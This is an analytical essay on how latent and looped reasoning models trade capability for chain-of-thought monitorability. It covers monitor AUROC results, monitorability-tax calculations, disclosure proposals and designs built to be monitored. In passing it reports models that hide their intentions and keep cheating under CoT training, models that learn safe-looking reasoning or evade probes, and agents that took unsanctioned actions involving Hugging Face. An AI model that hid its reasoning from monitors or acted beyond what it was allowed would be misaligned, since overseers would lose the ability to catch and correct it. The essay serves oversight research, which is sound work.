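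Two designs are rarely equally capable, so comparing them at equal capability usually requires interpolation. Suppose a model that reasons in text scores 50% with a monitorability of 0.70 at low effort, and 70% with a monitorability of 0.80 at high effort. A straight line between those points gives a monitorability of 0.75 at a score of 60%. If a latent model scores 60% with a monitorability of 0.65, its oversight cost at equal capability is 0.10. Comparing it with the text model at high effort would give 0.15, but 0.05 of that comes from the text model's extra effort.

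Comparing the designs at equal compute can produce a different ranking from comparing them at equal time. LOTUS, Fan and colleagues' looped model, nearly matched written reasoning on grade-school maths in less than half the time, but used far more computation. A developer who pays for each operation would choose written reasoning, while one who needs fast answers might choose LOTUS.

OpenAI drew a plot of this kind for ordinary models in December 2025. It trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. It measured capability as the average pass rate on graduate-level science questions, a maths contest and competitive programming, and monitorability as g-mean² on Guan and colleagues' evaluation suite. OpenAI ran each model at many levels of reasoning effort, so each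 appears as a curve on the plot.

Outsiders could draw the same plot for an open-weight latent model, because Guan and colleagues have released most of the datasets in the suite and the code for calculating g-mean².

### The monitorability tax

A larger model does more computation per token, so, like a looped model, it can do more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI therefore expected larger models to be less monitorable at the same capability. It found that a developer could usually replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at higher effort and get similar capability with better monitorability.

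The smaller model needs more inference compute, which is the compute used to run a model after training. OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax. If the developer instead used it to let the large model reason for longer, that model would score slightly higher on capability than the small one but be harder to monitor. OpenAI also uses "monitorability tax" for this difference in capability scores, which varies along the curves. OpenAI describes the trade as slightly less capability for far more monitorability.

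That result has some weaknesses. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend, possibly by chance. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the smaller models might lose more on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also left out waiting time, which matters because the smaller model has to write more.

The same comparison is possible for latent reasoning. In Fan and colleagues' tests, a 1-billion-parameter model that wrote out its steps scored 58.4%, while a 3-billion-parameter model using CODI scored 60.8%. Multiplying parameters by reasoning steps (about 25 written tokens or six continuous thoughts) gives a rough measure of the compute each spent on reasoning:

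Written: 1 × 25 = 25
CODI: 3 × 6 = 18

By this measure, choosing the small model with readable reasoning would lower accuracy by 2.4 points and increase the compute used for reasoning by about 40%, but it would reduce the memory needed for weights to a third. Ferreira and colleagues tested monitors only on models with a billion parameters, so we don't know how much this choice would improve monitorability.

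A developer can also use the extra compute only when something looks suspicious. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint, while keeping the original reasoning in view. In preliminary results, this made the models easier to monitor, especially when their original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit came from the new CoT that the models wrote before replying to the follow-up, and monitors improved less when they saw only the reply. The method should also work for looped models, which still write a CoT, but a purely latent model would have to be able to describe its earlier thoughts in words.

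*CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, used "monitorability tax" in an earlier sense, to mean the benefits a developer gives up by not training directly on the CoT. Adding a CoT monitor to the reward could make a model more capable and better behaved at first, but with too much of this training, the model kept cheating and hid its intentions.

Changes in training can also move the whole trade-off curve. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a model can learn to write safe-looking reasoning even when the monitor used in training sees only its outputs. The model may generalise from safe-looking outputs to safe-looking reasoning. Safe-looking reasoning may also make safe outputs more likely, so training reinforces it. The paper's two countermeasures gave a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one score without a loss on the other. A design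 may therefore do badly on the plot partly because of how its developer trained it.

### A calculation for the billion-parameter model

Ferreira and colleagues measured both accuracy and monitorability, so their arithmetic study allows a full calculation. CODI scored 55.5%, which is 6.4 points below written reasoning and 30.0 points above answering immediately. The monitors ran on versions trained further to use hints, for which the gaps were 5.1 and 29.1 points.

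The next table gives the oversight cost of switching from written reasoning to CODI, measured as the drop in AUROC. The classifier with the logit lens has no exact counterpart for written reasoning, so the table compares it with the ordinary text classifier. Each figure could be off by about 0.01 because of rounding.

| What the monitor uses | Cost on GSM8K | Cost on SVAMP (new problems) |
|---|---|---|
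| Text only | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Text and the logit lens | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.01 | 0.04 |

On GSM8K, the logit lens recovers about three-quarters of what a text-only monitor loses, but only about a quarter on SVAMP. Access to the model's internals helps less when the questions differ from those used to train the monitor, as they usually would in practice.

Written reasoning is both more accurate and easier to monitor than CODI in every row. CODI takes fewer steps, but on problems this short it saves only about 19 passes through a small model. That saving seems too small to justify being less accurate and harder to monitor, unless speed matters a great deal.

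CODI looks better if the only alternative is an immediate answer, perhaps because of a strict time limit. Compared with answering immediately, it adds 30 points of accuracy and lowers the AUROC by 0.06 for the text classifier and 0.01 for the probe. Even the 0.06 drop is hard to interpret, because question difficulty may explain much of the classifier's success on immediate answers.

On the commonsense questions, CODI scored higher than written reasoning on both accuracy and monitorability, but the model that answered immediately was more accurate than either. A plot of only the two reasoning models would make latent reasoning look like an improvement with no downside, even though reasoning barely helped on this task.

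### From AUROC to damage

A drop of 0.11 in AUROC could be trivial for a maths tutor and unacceptable for an agent with access to a company's servers. To compare it with a saving in money, a developer has to choose an alarm threshold and work out how many more cases the monitor would miss there. The extra expected loss per task is then

rate of misbehaviour × drop in recall × damage that detection would have prevented

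Suppose that serious misbehaviour occurs once in 100,000 tasks, that recall falls by 10 percentage points, and that catching a case prevents $10,000 of damage. The extra loss is

0.00001 × 0.10 × $10,000 = $0.01 per task

If latent reasoning saves a tenth of a cent per task, the loss is ten times the saving. If misbehaviour occurs once in 10 million tasks instead, the loss is a tenth of the saving. These numbers are invented, but the answer depends heavily on the rate of misbehaviour, which developers know poorly.

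They also learn about that rate partly by reading chains of thought. Pachocki calls CoT monitoring OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work, and considers the ability to check them arguably more important than the methods. A developer who gives up readable reasoning therefore loses some of the evidence needed to decide whether giving it up was safe. The formula leaves out this loss. It also assumes that damage averages out over many tasks, but the damage from a single catastrophe would not.

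Readable reasoning improves oversight only if someone or something reads it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, discuss a hacking incident in which OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity, but the system wasn't running at the time. Expense is one reason for leaving monitors off. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, cite cases where monitoring adds 20% to the cost of running the model. The comparison should include this expense, since a probe may be much cheaper to run than a second language model reading thousands of tokens.

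### What developers could report

Only developers can make most of these comparisons for frontier models, and outsiders can't see the results unless developers publish them. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to report on all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes they never plan to release. It argues that public understanding would otherwise fall behind, and that a company can drop an architecture more easily early in its development.

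For each group of models, companies would report the opaque serial depth of the deepest model in real use and of typical ones. A third party would verify the figures without needing to see the architecture. Redwood Research suggests that it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to tell the verifier if the company's account is false. Companies would ideally also disclose whether their agents exchange hidden states or store shared memories as vectors, because some ways of sharing a cache could allow a lot of hidden communication while adding little depth.

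The proposal's other measure compares two kinds of growth. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. A company would estimate how much a new architecture or training method raises overall ECI, and how much it raises a version of ECI measured without a CoT. It would then compare the two increases with the historical trend:

excess = rise in no-CoT ECI − (usual ratio × rise in overall ECI)

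Watts and Sokol write that, until Astra, no-CoT capability had for years grown about half as fast as capability with a CoT. If the same ratio held on this index, a change that raised overall ECI by 4 points should raise no-CoT ECI by about 2. If no-CoT ECI rose by 5 instead, the extra 3 points would suggest that the change favours hidden reasoning.

To make the measure hard to game, Redwood Research wants companies to fine-tune each model on similar tasks first, so that it shows what it can really do without writing. The measure would still miss a steady decline, because if every new method raised both numbers in the usual proportion, the excess would stay at zero while models became able to do more and more without writing. The absolute no-CoT score should therefore appear next to the excess.

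Pretraining could produce such a decline. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published perplexity figures for OpenAI's models and proposed perplexity as a shared basis for safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures help competitors, but judged the need for common safety measures more urgent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the data for 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

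OpenAI's research indicates that lower perplexity brings more silent reasoning. If so, hidden reasoning may now be growing faster than any pre-2026 trend would predict. draganover therefore asks every frontier developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons. OpenAI has already done so, and Anthropic has published perplexity scores.

Davies and Bearman start from the finished model instead. They scored 21 candidate indicators for usefulness and practicality and kept five:

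| Indicator | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Access | Raw CoTs and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified third parties |
| Naturalness | A score for how easily a person can follow the CoT |
| Faithfulness | Results of tests for various ways in which a CoT can misrepresent the computation |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitoring system |
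| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the CoT than with the actions alone |

Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. No company had reported all five items on their list, but at least one company had reported each item. Most results came from the companies' private tests, which outsiders can't repeat or compare. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with evaluators working inside the companies or with an independent verification body. Access to the models' chains of thought (CoTs) is first on their list because outsiders can't check the other four items without it. Companies have reason to hesitate over sharing raw CoTs, since competitors could train on them and some contain dangerous information.

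Uplift is the indicator closest to oversight cost, but it can mislead on its own. Astra's CoT was less useful to a monitor than its predecessor's, while its actions were easier to monitor. Both changes reduce uplift, but only the first makes oversight harder. Publishing the monitor's scores with and without the CoT, as well as the difference, would let readers distinguish the two changes.

Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure will also change what companies build. A company may be unwilling to make sacrifices for monitorability if it suspects that its competitors aren't doing the same, and shared figures could reassure it. Disclosure also makes a decline in monitorability embarrassing. As they point out, though, OpenAI reported Astra's decline, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway. Redwood Research goes further and asks each company to publish a policy stating which architectures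 it considers risky, what evidence would show that one is safe after all, and how it trades performance against monitorability. Each company would also disclose roughly how much of its research compute and staff goes into the risky architectures. This wouldn't oblige a company to turn down a profitable design, but it would let outsiders argue about the decision before the model exists.

### Designs that leave something to monitor

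Ferreira and colleagues suggest treating monitorability as a constraint when designing a latent model. One option is a hybrid that reasons partly in text. Existing hybrids use text where it helps the model's performance. Latent Thoughts Tuning, for instance, switches to vectors where the model is least certain of the next word. A hybrid built for oversight might instead require text at those points, where the model is more likely to be making a decision.

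Placing text between latent steps doesn't necessarily limit hidden computation. Suppose a model runs six continuous thoughts, writes a sentence and runs six more. While it writes, its upper layers can still attend to the earlier thoughts, so the last hidden state of the sentence can carry their results into the next latent phase even if the sentence doesn't state them. To prevent this, the model would have to discard the earlier thoughts and keep only the sentence. DiffusionGemma does something similar between blocks, passing on finished text and resetting its vectors. But discarding the thoughts also loses anything the model didn't write down, which may include some of what made latent reasoning useful.

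Ferreira and colleagues' other suggestion is to reserve some of the latent positions for the monitor. A model with eight continuous thoughts might use six freely and be trained to reveal a chosen property, such as reliance on a hint, in the other two. The weakness is that the reserved thoughts could become a report that the model's real reasoning doesn't depend on. Ferreira and colleagues also ask whether such signals would survive reinforcement learning, given that other researchers have trained models to evade probes.

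Watts and Sokol propose a design in which a monitor tracks only which parts of a model are active, so it doesn't need to read the reasoning. The design extends the mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router selects which parts of the network process each token. They would train some parts to hold dangerous skills, such as virology or hacking, and others to hold strategic skills, such as deception and long-term planning. A general "commander" module would pass each token to the specialist modules it needs, and a final module would combine their results.

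An active virology module might mean that a student is asking about vaccines. Watts and Sokol expect virology to be combined with deception and planning much less often in innocent use, so that combination would trigger an alarm. The system could then switch off the dangerous module or require permission for further actions. The commander could also write a visible reasoning token and feed it back to itself, so the design still allows a readable CoT.

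The signal is reliable only if the skills stay where training put them. Watts and Sokol would label the training data by skill, force each example through the matching parts, and limit how much the other parts learn from it. They haven't built the model, and they acknowledge that skills could leak into the general modules, that separating them could reduce capability, and that developers may have to build the separation in from the start. Deception seems especially hard to confine, because summarising a novel or spotting a scam also requires understanding it. Even a perfect version would show which skills the model used but not its conclusions.

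### How much monitorability should developers give up?

Some critics would not give up any oversight. Marcus called OpenAI's reported technique a red line for AI safety. Hashim quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The best argument for this position is more about the precedent than about Astra itself. According to Fortune (2026), several experts worried mainly that OpenAI would make looping normal and that competitors would copy it and go further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

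A firm rule has an advantage over case-by-case judgement in such a race. Each step may reduce monitorability only slightly and bring a clear gain, so a company that weighs each step separately could accept them all and lose more monitorability in total than it would ever have chosen to. OpenAI also describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, which are its arguments that a system is safe enough, so every loss weakens the basis for other decisions.

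Taken literally, however, the rule would forbid far more than looping. Larger models and better pretraining also let models do more without writing out their reasoning, so a company would also have to stop improving ordinary transformers. A narrower rule, such as refusing any architecture that lowers monitorability at equal capability, is easier to defend. The evidence from Ouro and Nanbeige doesn't settle whether using a few loops would break this narrower rule.

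Pachocki's defence of Astra suggests allowing more hidden computation, up to a limit. TNW (2026) reported that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". If critics treat a model within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth as if it had already abandoned readable reasoning, competitors may conclude that they have nothing left to preserve. Ordinary models also get deeper over time. It would be odd to forbid running 50 layers twice while allowing 100 different layers, which probably add more capability for silent reasoning. A limit on depth would permit designs like Loopie, which is only slightly deeper than its ordinary counterpart, but exclude a model that runs a thousand continuous thoughts in a row. A company could check its design against the limit before paying for training.

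A limit on depth would need a fixed reference point, because if each new model could be twice as deep as the one before, three generations would multiply depth by eight. No one knows where to set the limit, since even modest increases in depth may matter. It also wouldn't restrict the changes in pretraining and reinforcement learning that OpenAI blames for much of the decline.

Watts and Sokol draw the opposite lesson from that decline, and argue that CoT monitoring must not remain the best way to see what a model is thinking. Models produce the CoT themselves and are getting better at controlling it. Watts and Sokol also expect ordinary words to take on more private meanings as training packs more into each token, and companies to favour denser reasoning because it is cheaper. If readable reasoning is going to fail anyway, a developer who spends money to preserve it is only delaying the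 failure, and might do better to spend that money on signals that a model can't easily suppress.

This is a good argument for developing alternatives but a weaker one for giving up text before they work. Probes need labelled examples of the behaviour they look for, and Watts and Sokol's own design is untested. OpenAI found that letting a monitor reason for longer improved its performance faster when it could read the CoT than when it saw only actions, so readable reasoning may become more useful as monitors improve. Text also helps researchers build a replacement, because they can check a new probe or verbaliser against what a model wrote, which they can't do once the model stops writing.

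Pachocki hopes both to make CoTs more monitorable and to train monitors with direct access to a model's internals. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and writes that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary. He doesn't say what level of monitorability would trigger that decision.
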